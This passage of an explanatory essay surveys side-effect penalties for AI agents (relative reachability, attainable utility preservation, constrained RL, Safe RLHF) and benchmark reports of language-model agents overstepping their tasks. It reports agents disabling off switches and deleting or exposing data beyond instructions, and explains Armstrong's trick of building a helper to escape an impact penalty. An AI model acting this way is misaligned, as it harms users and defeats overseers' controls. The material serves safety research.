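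*Offsetting* means undoing the useful result of the agent's own work. Suppose a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under the inaction baseline the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect its 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

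Stepwise inaction removes this incentive. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safely off the belt, so the agent incurs no further penalty and has no reason to put it back.

*Magnitude insensitivity* means ignoring how large an effect is, and it comes from the deviation measure. In the box world, the agent ends up on the other side of the box whichever way it pushes, and it can't restore the exact starting position. Unreachability therefore gives both routes the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one, which pushes the box into a corner. Relative reachability gives that route a higher penalty than the other because it makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

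### Results on the test boards

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with every combination of baseline and deviation measure. The main results were:

| Deviation measure and baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability, inaction | Pass | Depends on γ | Fail |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
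| Relative reachability, starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Pass | Depends on the version | Pass |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

With the inaction baseline, unreachability passed the belt test only when γ was 1. Relative reachability also passed only when γ was 1, and only if it counted just losses, as in the formula above. Under those settings, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty because the agent can always put it back, so the agent has nothing to offset. The related measure behind attainable utility preservation, which compares how well an agent could pursue various goals, also passed all three tests with stepwise inaction.

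Only the box test shows a penalty preventing damage. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance, agents with no penalty scored 0 on that test, 0.98 with the vase on the belt and 0.8 with the sushi. The vase and sushi tests mainly check whether a penalty makes a harmless agent harmful. In the sushi test, routes that disturb the dish are no shorter than the best route that avoids it, so an agent with no penalty has no incentive to disturb it and usually doesn't.

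One of the passes is misleading. The agent can't return the sushi to the beginning of the belt, so the starting state is unreachable whatever the agent does. Its unreachability is always 1, which gives the agent no reason to touch the dish. DeepMind Safety Research's *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* says that this penalty arguably passes "for the wrong reason". Krakovna told AXRP that the pass was an artefact of the test.

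Another test let agents disable an off switch that would otherwise stop them before they reached the goal. With relative reachability and the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses of reachability, but left it alone when the penalty counted gains as well. However, penalising gains can also discourage useful changes. Krakovna and colleagues didn't run this test with the stepwise baseline, which they preferred, because their method for it assumed a world without chance events.

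### Choosing the penalty weight

For each design, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance, measured by a score the agent never saw. The results therefore show that a good weight existed for some designs, but not that a designer who hadn't foreseen the damage could find it.

The box world illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the corner route adds 0.5 to the deviation in total, the safer route adds 0.2, and doing nothing scores 0. The agent's total reward is 45 − 0.5β for the corner route and 43 − 0.2β for the safer one. Any weight β between about 7 and 215 makes the safer route best, so the designer has plenty of room for error.

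Suppose the safer route adds 0.49, so the measure barely distinguishes the two. The agent then uses the corner if β is below 90 and does nothing if β is above 90, so no weight makes it take the safer route.

Armstrong and Levinstein warned of a similar danger for a cautious designer, who might start with a penalty weight so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI becomes useful. The range of weights that make the AI both useful and safe could be tiny or might not exist, and the next small reduction could lead straight to dangerous behaviour. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that lowering the weight by fixed amounts could skip this range every time.

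### Delayed damage and the open door

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the vase is broken in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore used *inaction rollouts*, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. They compare the prediction from the current state with the one from the baseline, and penalize the agent for the fall as soon as it lets go.

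Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a gap in this solution. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The rollout predicts the damage, so the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty. Leaving it open adds no further penalty, because once the door is open, the vase breaks by default.

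In a post that Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter, Krakovna gives a more serious example. An agent driving a car accelerates towards its destination, and the car will run a red light where a pedestrian is crossing unless the agent brakes. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, so it has no further reason to stop.

The 2020 paper therefore recommended going back to inaction from the start as the baseline. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. To prevent the agent from putting the vase back, Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving the task reward for as long as the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue.

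Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. A continuing reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to outweigh real side effects. Many tasks have no clear end after which the reward could continue. An agent that earns reward for as long as it runs would also have a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved. Other researchers have continued to use stepwise inaction, including in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

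### Larger worlds

To compute relative reachability exactly, the agent has to work out whether it can get from each state to every other state. A robot with 100 possible positions in a room with ten breakable objects has 102,400 states, which form more than ten billion pairs.

The 2020 paper tested a related method that is easier to approximate. It rewards an agent for being able to reach randomly chosen goals after its current task, but only to the extent that it could also have reached them by doing nothing. In worlds without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The table shows the average number of times per episode that agents disturbed the sushi or caused a side effect:

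| Method | Sushi | Vase on the path | One box | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Future goals, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future goals with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future goals with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.04 |

This experiment includes the original problem of a vase on the shortest path, and the exact method solved it. The weight was also set more realistically, at the highest value that still let the agent complete its task. But with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the approximate method, which used a small neural network, still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward.

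### Unsafe defaults and what people value

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible comparison. That is usually reasonable for a cleaning robot, which can stop where it is, but not for a self-driving car on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so the car is already wrecked in the baseline and the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in it. A better baseline would have the car follow the road, but someone would then have to define safe inaction separately for each task.

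The amount of change can also be a poor guide to the amount of harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless gas. Raising the penalty weight wouldn't fix this, because at a high enough weight the AI would shut the plant down.

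Relative reachability has the same weakness because it gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. Krakovna told AXRP that a useful measure of impact probably can't ignore human values altogether. If so, designers still have to find out what people value, which is the work a general penalty was supposed to reduce. Krakovna was unsure how much easier this would be than learning the whole objective, but thought a separate penalty term might at least make the reward easier to understand.

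## The penalty for changing what an agent could achieve

Relative reachability is impractical to compute exactly in a large world. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) is easier to compute because it needs only a few goals. It penalises an agent when an action changes how well the agent could pursue those goals, even if it never pursues them. In a game with billions of possible states, AUP prevented between a quarter and nearly three quarters of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused, but it has loopholes that a capable agent could exploit. In 2026, researchers trained a simpler penalty into language-model agents, which requires someone to list the harmful actions in advance.

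### The formula and one step

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, imagine a designer who will correct a faulty reward function after noticing the fault. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken equipment in a factory, for example. Since nobody knows yet what the corrected reward will require, the agent should stay able to do many different things.

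The designer supplies some *auxiliary goals*, which are extra reward functions that serve only as a measure. For each goal, *Q*(action) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took that action now and then did its best at that goal, with later rewards counting for less. The agent receives

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

penalty = sum over the goals of |*Q*(action) − *Q*(doing nothing)|

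scale = sum over the goals of *Q*(doing nothing)

where λ is the penalty weight. The scale makes the units of the auxiliary goals irrelevant. If a designer multiplied all their rewards by 1,000, the penalty and the scale would both grow a thousandfold and the ratio would stay the same.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching a door, and a vase stands in its way. One auxiliary goal pays for keeping flowers in the vase, and the other pays for sitting at a charger. The table shows how much the robot could still earn on each goal after its next step:

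| Next step | Flowers | Charger |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 11 |
| Walk around the vase | 10 | 9 |

Walking through the vase changes the two values by 10 and 1. With a scale of 20 and λ at 0.67, the setting Turner and colleagues normally used, the robot loses 0.67 × 11/20, or about 0.37 points. Walking around the vase changes one value by 1, so the robot loses about 0.03 points. Even if the detour takes two more steps, each with the same small penalty, it is still much better.

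The penalty also applies when the robot gets closer to the charger, although that is a gain. Relative reachability normally penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains too, because an agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would never discourage that.

The scale also gives the designer a reference point for choosing λ. In the test worlds, reaching the task's goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

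### Why random goals can protect a vase

For each auxiliary goal in these experiments, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random value between 0 and 1, without regard to vases or boxes. Such goals can still protect things nobody named, because one destructive action makes many goals harder to achieve at once.

As a simplified example, suppose each random goal has one state that satisfies it best, and breaking a vase puts half of all states out of reach. Each goal then has a 50 per cent chance of losing its best state. With five goals, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97 per cent. In the box world, about five random goals were enough to keep the box out of the corner. If the agent's ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to its ability to pursue another, a designer would need to generate an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "don't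 damage anything".

The calculation also shows that random goals will usually miss the loss of a very small share of states. If an action rules out only one state in a thousand, five random goals have about a 0.5 per cent chance of detecting the loss, even if that state matters a great deal to somebody.

On five small boards, an AUP agent that could predict several steps ahead passed every test. It didn't wedge the box in the corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt or block a pallet on its way to someone. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and conveyor-belt tests. Turner and colleagues attributed these failures to its baseline and its neglect of gains, and expected it to pass all five tests if it adopted AUP's choices on both. AUP was therefore safer on these boards because of those two choices, not its random goals. The random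 goals reduced the computation it needed, because the agent learns one set of values per goal and doesn't have to compare every pair of states.

### A test with billions of states

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so disturbing one cell can change a whole region. They wrote that relative reachability and AUP would need further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds like this.

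In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. The reward didn't depend on the green cells. At the end of each episode, the researchers compared the green cells with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted. A perfect side-effect score was 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically added 4.

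Random values for billions of separate states would have been far too hard to learn, so the researchers produced a single auxiliary goal in three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the board into one number.
2. That number became the auxiliary goal. For a million steps, a second network learned how high the agent could push it from different positions.
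3. The agent trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing its ability to raise the number. The penalty weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent could learn the task before the penalty became strong.

Nobody decided what the number should stand for. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

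| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The researchers also tried a much simpler penalty, which subtracted points for every cell that differed from its starting state. On the three tasks where the board didn't change by itself, this penalty protected the green cells well, and on two of those tasks it protected them better than AUP did. But agents with this penalty earned less reward, because it penalised them for moving a crate even if they could easily put it back. Where new cells kept appearing, these agents wandered and usually earned nothing.

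Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the boards they had trained on, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new ones. In another experiment with more varied boards, side effects increased, but every version of AUP still caused fewer than PPO. At a penalty weight of 0.5 the agents became more cautious, and at higher weights they stopped moving.

Some of the results are hard to explain. One auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, the opposite of what happened on the small boards. Agents with the penalty also sometimes learned the task faster than agents without it, and the researchers suggest that the penalty may have guided the penalized agents towards the reward. So it is unclear how much of the improvement came from preserving the agent's options.

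### Preparing for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues started from a similar idea in their future-task method. They argued that side effects matter because people will later want the agent to do other jobs in the same place. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it afterward. The method therefore gives an agent a bonus for staying able to reach random goals.

To remove the incentive to interfere, they imagine a second agent in the world as it would be if the first had done nothing. Both agents head for the same goal, and before weighting, the bonus for that goal is

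γ^max(*n*, *n*′)

where *n* is the number of steps the real agent needs, *n*′ is the number the imagined one needs, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the imagined agent needs 20 steps. The bonus is about 0.82 if the real agent needs 20 steps or fewer, and about 0.61 if it needs 50. Getting closer than the imagined agent earns nothing extra, and neither does staying able to reach a goal that the imagined agent can't reach.

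AUP and the future-task bonus differ most when an agent could become more capable. Suppose an agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables its off switch. The imagined agent that did nothing would be off and unable to reach any goal, so the bonus is zero whatever the real agent does. The bonus therefore gives the agent no reason to leave the switch alone, whereas AUP does. But AUP would also penalise a robot for repairing a broken lift, because a working lift makes many goals easier.

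### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed low-impact AI with Levinstein, found a way for a capable agent to escape AUP. In the post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Suppose the agent stands eight steps from the button:

1. The agent assembles a second robot but leaves its legs until last. The agent's own quickest way to the button is still eight steps, so it pays no penalty.
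2. It programs the robot to stand still for two turns and then do whatever would complete the agent's task.
3. It attaches the legs. The robot is about to stand still, so the agent's route to the button is no shorter or longer than before.
4. From then on, the agent does nothing. Its action is the same as the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero while the helper does as it likes.

Comparing the world with one in which the agent had done nothing from the start closes part of this loophole. The helper can no longer press the button without a penalty to the agent, but it can still move next to the button. The agent would be penalized for moving there itself, because it would become better able to press the button. The helper's position doesn't affect the agent's own ability, provided the helper doesn't take orders from the agent. When the agent uses such a helper, the penalty therefore discourages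 only pressing the button, rather than gaining the ability to press it.

The trick works less well when the agent loses an ability. If it gives its only pair of legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the button and is penalized for the loss. Armstrong therefore thinks that helpers undermine AUP, which was supposed to limit an agent's power, more than they undermine relative reachability, which is mainly meant to prevent losses. The agent doesn't need a helper, either. If it can rig itself so that it can't turn while walking, it can pass the button without ever being able to press it.

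Readers of the post disagreed about how serious this is. One pointed out that the penalty can't distinguish a helper from a person. He or she thought a robust version would need detailed knowledge of the environment, much as people need to know a child's age to decide who is responsible for a broken vase. Another replied that responsibility was irrelevant and that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. SafeLife is weak evidence for that reply, because its agents were far from able to design a helper.

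A designer could also make the agent's own task the only auxiliary goal, so that a helper good at the task might count as a gain in power. But the penalty was meant to stop the agent from breaking vases that have no bearing on the task, and it would no longer do that.

### Late harms, defaults and other people

AUP's simplest version compares one action with one moment of inaction, and can miss harm that comes later. In the off-switch test, the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. If it waited for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so waiting hardly reduced its options. Turner and colleagues calculate the penalty for an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once gets a penalty of 1, but would get 250 if compared with actual shutdown. The agent using the one-step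 comparison disabled the switch. The version that passed the test predicted several steps of inaction, which requires a good model of the world. Such predictions still don't solve the problem that Krakovna and colleagues illustrated with the open door.

Both methods also need a definition of doing nothing. SafeLife provides an action for it, but Turner and colleagues note that some environments don't. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to later work. The choice can be difficult for software agents. An agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database might do more damage by stopping than by carrying on.

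Another weakness is that both methods measure the agent's own options. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the future-task bonus depends on the agent's own ability to complete later tasks. Suppose a tall robot tidies a kitchen by moving every plate to the top shelf. It can still reach the plates, so its options have barely changed, but the children who live there can no longer lay the table. A designer could instead measure what the children can do. Turner and colleagues mention a method that preserves another agent's ability to reach its goals, but their own method doesn't model anyone else. To measure other people's options, the designer would need to know who they are and roughly what they want.

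### Side effects of language-model agents

A language-model agent with access to a computer can delete a file while doing a task, just as a robot can break a vase. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents complete a task and cause harm along the way. Each task has one hidden program that checks whether the agent did the job and another that checks for a particular kind of damage.

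In one task, a user wanted to append one file to another and number the lines, using a script that could run twice without adding the same text again. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file after copying it. The script worked, but the user lost the contents of a file they had never asked the agent to change.

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it with the harm | Completed it without the harm |
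|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

Chen and colleagues started with 200 harmless tasks, had language models reword them until a weaker agent completed the job and caused damage, and kept the 150 best examples. These figures therefore don't show how often agents do damage in ordinary work, but they do show that stronger agents often make the same mistakes as weaker ones. Human reviewers checked 25 tasks and judged 84 per cent of them valid, so some of the recorded harms may be unfairly counted against the agents. But each task checks for only one kind of harm, and the test can't detect anything the agent undid before it finished.

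Small changes in the wording of instructions can make a large difference to how agents behave. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, classified harmless-looking changes to instructions that led agents to do damage. In 22.9 per cent of cases, the new wording emphasised a clean or tidy result, which encouraged agents to delete things. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code exceeded its instructions in 17.1 per cent of scenarios when they didn't spell out what it was allowed to do, and in none of the same scenarios when they did. The agent seems to have relied on the explicit permission instead of working out the limits from the task, so a test that always states the limits will make agents look safer than they are.

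The design of the program around the model also affects how often an agent takes unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises work by Qu and colleagues, who made about 7,500 runs with four agent products. Products that let the model continue by itself had substantially more unrequested actions than OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing.

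*SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks, across combinations of four agent programs and five models. It adapted its scenarios to provoke such actions, so the figure doesn't measure how often they occur in normal use. In a task that asked only for a database migration, all four combinations illustrated in the paper exposed a live system's passwords.

Some of the unrequested changes that agents make remain after the task is over. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test with simulated office accounts, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to do a one-time email clean-up and created at least 23 permanent filters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to lock down sensitive files and also removed public access to a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose.

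Agents can also repeat an action that should happen only once. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a finding by Li that leading agents repeated a change to stored data in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. If the change is a payment, the user pays twice. Labels that let a system recognise a repeated request cut such repetition from 28 to 4 per cent without changing the agent's training.

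User reports confirm that such damage happens outside tests, though they can't show how common it is. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined incidents with coding agents and found 48 that involved financial loss, mostly because an agent had set up more computing resources than the job needed. The agents' code passed its checks, which didn't measure the cost of running it.

### Penalties in and around language models

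Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained language-model agents with a penalty for forbidden actions, such as deleting a database, and a small bonus for required precautions. Fixed rules check each action as the agent takes it. The agent still receives its usual reward for completing the task.

They tested this with a small model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Useful actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode, so the drop in harm didn't come from agents doing less. The agents completed 9.7 per cent of tasks with the penalty and 12.2 per cent without it, a difference within the variation between training runs. Both groups succeeded too rarely for the test to show whether a strong agent would keep its abilities. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, agents kept a high success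 rate with almost no violations.

When Li and Shi removed the reward for completing the task, doing nothing became the easiest way to avoid a penalty, and the success rate fell to zero in every run.

OpenAI dealt with one kind of damage in a similar way. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. During training, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them in place.

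Both kinds of training depend on someone knowing what to protect. The rules in *RLVP* can cover databases and OpenAI's reward can cover users' edits, but neither directly discourages damage that nobody thought of. AUP was supposed to avoid this limitation. Applying it to a language-model agent would mean estimating how every command changes what the agent could later do on a whole computer, which is much harder than making that estimate in SafeLife.

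Other researchers have borrowed AUP's structure without adding it to the reward a model is trained on. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) uses an extension of AUP as one of five objectives, ranked in strict order of priority, in a proof that an agent will accept correction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a similar penalty when a language-model agent chooses between actions. Several weaker models act as overseers and score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious default. The penalty therefore depends on how the overseers rate an action rather than on what the agent could achieve afterwards.

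Their method also adjusts the penalty weight as it goes. After each action, it changes the weight by

step size × (loss − target rate)

where the loss is 1 for a single violation and 0 for a safe action. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 10 per cent, each violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each safe action lowers it by 0.01. The weight is therefore steady when one action in ten is a violation. In a text adventure with ethical choices, this target reduced violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, while the average game reward fell from 54 to 49, a difference within the variation between runs. The method needs a reliable record of which actions did harm, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it learns to be cautious only after something has gone wrong.

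## Pricing, capping or reporting the missing cost

A designer who can name the missing cost can subtract it from the score, limit it, or publish it beside the score. At the invented school, the right weight and the right limit lead to the same spending, but setting each one requires different knowledge. Language model developers use a method that turns a limit into a weight during training, and in tests it has made models less harmful. The method depends heavily on an accurate measure of harm, and a model can sometimes reduce the measured harm without reducing the actual harm.

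### Weights and caps at the school

Suppose the league table now subtracts a penalty of *w* points for each unit the school spends. The managers then maximise

10√*x* − *wx*

They stop spending at *x* = 25/*w*², where one more unit would add exactly *w* points to the original score, or at the ceiling of 100 if that comes first.

| Penalty weight | Spending | Net benefit to students |
|---|---|---|
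| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 39 | 23.4 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 |

The right weight for the penalty is 1, because a point of score is worth one unit to students. A weight of 0.5 achieves nothing, since the managers still spend up to the ceiling. With a weight of 5, the school spends so little that its students miss most of the available benefit, though they are still better off than with no penalty. U.S. News now gives graduates' debt a small weight, which may be too small to change what colleges charge.

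A cap of 25 on spending also gives a net benefit of 25. A cap of 50 gives 20.7 and a cap of 12.5 gives 22.9, so a designer who is wrong by a factor of two loses less with a cap than with a weight. This result depends on the curve used here, on which spending responds very strongly to the weight.

To set the weight, the designer only has to know what a point of score is worth to students, because the managers know how spending affects teaching. To set the cap, the designer has to know both. Suppose better methods double the benefit from every level of spending, so that the score becomes 20√*x*. The best spending level is now 100, with a net benefit of 100. A weight of 1 leads the school to spend that amount, while a cap of 25 limits the net benefit to 75.

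Now suppose the teaching stays the same but examiners mark more generously, so every score doubles. With a weight of 1, the school again spends 100, and this time its students gain nothing. The cap of 25 is still right. A weight therefore needs correcting when the meaning of the score changes, and a cap when the school's circumstances change. Length penalties and token budgets for language models differ in the same way.

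Publishing the fees beside the score requires the least knowledge, because the compilers only need to know what students pay. It also lets each family decide how much a higher score is worth. A family that values a point of score at half a unit would do best at a school that spends 6.25, while a family that values it at one unit would do best at a school that spends 25, so no single formula suits both. But publication changes what managers do only if enough families act on the fees, and if families choose by rank alone, the school still spends 100.

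### Turning a cap into a weight

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses a reward, write a cap like this:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ *d*

The usual way to solve this, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is to let the penalty weight change during training. The program trains the agent to maximise

reward − λ × (cost − *d*)

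where λ is the weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier. From time to time it updates the weight with a rule like the one Overman and Bayati use:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − *d*)

The weight never goes below zero. For the school, with a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, the first rounds are:

| Round | Weight | Spending | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | +0.75 |
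| 2 | 0.75 | 44.4 | +0.19 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 28.0 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 26.3 | +0.01 |

The weight approaches 1, although the designer supplied only the limit. If the limit were 1, the weight would approach 5. With this method, the designer therefore does not have to search for a weight, but still has to choose a limit. If the step size were ten times as large, the weight would never settle, and the school would swing between spending almost nothing and spending about 100.

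A real agent doesn't find its best response in every round, so the program adjusts the agent and the weight a little at a time. The program usually learns to predict the reward and the cost that follow from each situation. When an action leads to a higher cost than predicted, training makes that action less likely, and a higher weight strengthens the effect.

Because the limit applies to the average, an agent that does no damage on nine days and 10 units on the tenth meets a limit of 1 unit a day.

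### A separate model for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models trained on human preferences, to their knowledge for the first time. Developers had usually trained a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful but also more harmful than a refusal. A worker choosing between them must decide how much each quality matters, so the workers' choices implicitly set the relative weight of the two qualities.

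Dai and colleagues asked workers to rank the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety, and to mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate *cost model* on the safety judgements. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive number and harmless ones a negative number.

The limit first required every answer to score zero or less. Because that is hard to guarantee, the researchers replaced it with a limit on the average score, plus an adjustable margin. Without the margin, nine answers at −1 and one at +8 would pass, since they average −0.1. Human evaluators found that the model, Alpaca-7B, was significantly more helpful and more harmless after three rounds of training. Adjusting the weight also balanced these two aims better than keeping it fixed.

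Later researchers changed different parts of this design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the plain average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and tests it on three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The guarantee can cover only harm that the cost model detects. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

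*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares a reward-only model with Safe RLHF and a newer method. The percentages show how often each model beat the model it started from.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| Newer method | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

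Training on helpfulness alone made the model less harmful, so the omitted cost fell as the score was optimized, as the teachers' ill health did at the school. The paper explains that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to go together in language, unlike speed and avoiding collisions in a robot. Limiting the cost reduced it much further. It also increased helpfulness, which is more surprising because a limit only removes options and can't raise the highest reward available. The reward-only run had probably stopped short of that maximum.

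### When the cost measure is biased

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tested limits on a small model that answers questions about images. Some test prompts hide a harmful request in a picture, for example as text on a card. A limit on harm alone would encourage the model to refuse everything, which is another cost, so Han set two limits, each with its own weight. The model was to help with at most 10 per cent of harmful requests and refuse at most 10 per cent of legitimate ones.

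A second model scored the answers during training. It was good at identifying the more harmful of two answers but bad at estimating rates. On one set of legitimate requests, its scores implied that 18 per cent of the answers were refusals, when the labelled rate was 2 per cent. The weight on refusals therefore kept rising even though the model being trained hardly ever refused, which worked against the limit on harm. Han then used a few hundred labelled answers to correct the scores.

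| Method | Harmful answers to adversarial prompts | Refusals of legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Training without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits with uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits with corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Instruction to decline harmful requests, no training | 5.0% | 25% |

The first three rows are averages over three training runs. The correction prevented more harm than the limits did without it. Refusals rose slightly, but the test had only 100 legitimate requests, so the difference is about three answers. A simple instruction prevented nearly as much harm, but it made the model refuse a quarter of legitimate requests.

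Han shows that if the weight settles between zero and its maximum, the true rate equals the limit minus the scorer's bias. If the scorer overstates harm by 4 percentage points, a limit of 10 per cent gives a true rate of 6 per cent. If it overstates refusals by 16 points, the true rate would have to be −6 per cent, which is impossible, so the weight rises to its maximum. If the scorer understates harm enough, the model always appears to be within the limit and the weight falls to zero.

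To check this, Han distorted another scorer's numbers while keeping its ranking of the answers the same. When the numbers were too high, both weights reached their maximum in all three runs. When they were too low, the weight on harm fell to zero and 12.2 per cent of answers were harmful, no better than with no limit.

With that scorer undistorted, a limit of 10 per cent brought harm down to 7.6 per cent in one run. The weight peaked at about 2 and settled at 1.42. When Han repeated the training with a fixed weight of 2, harm was 8.1 per cent, but with a fixed weight of 1.42 it was 12 per cent. Unlike at the school, the final weight did not reproduce the result, probably because the higher weight earlier in training had already changed the model. A fixed weight of 2 worked less well with the first scorer, where harm was 9.7 per cent.

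Setting a limit does not guarantee that it will be met either. With a limit of 5 per cent, 6.5 per cent of the answers were harmful, because training ended while the weight was still rising. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancelled Han's weight, as it can cancel the weight of a length penalty. The limits worked only after Han changed that step.

### Freezing the other attributes or updating the proxy

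All of these methods need a number for the missing cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two other remedies work in their model, where the proxy can never include every attribute at once.

One approach is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. If the platform with the four-attribute feed can't change diversity and well-being, it raises revenue and quality from 3 units each to 5 and reaches the best possible utility of 20. It can reach that maximum only because diversity and well-being start at their ideal levels of 5 units each. If they started at 2 each, freezing them would limit utility to 17.6. At the school, freezing the fees is the same as capping them at what the school already spends, so a school that spends 4 units stays at a net benefit of 16.

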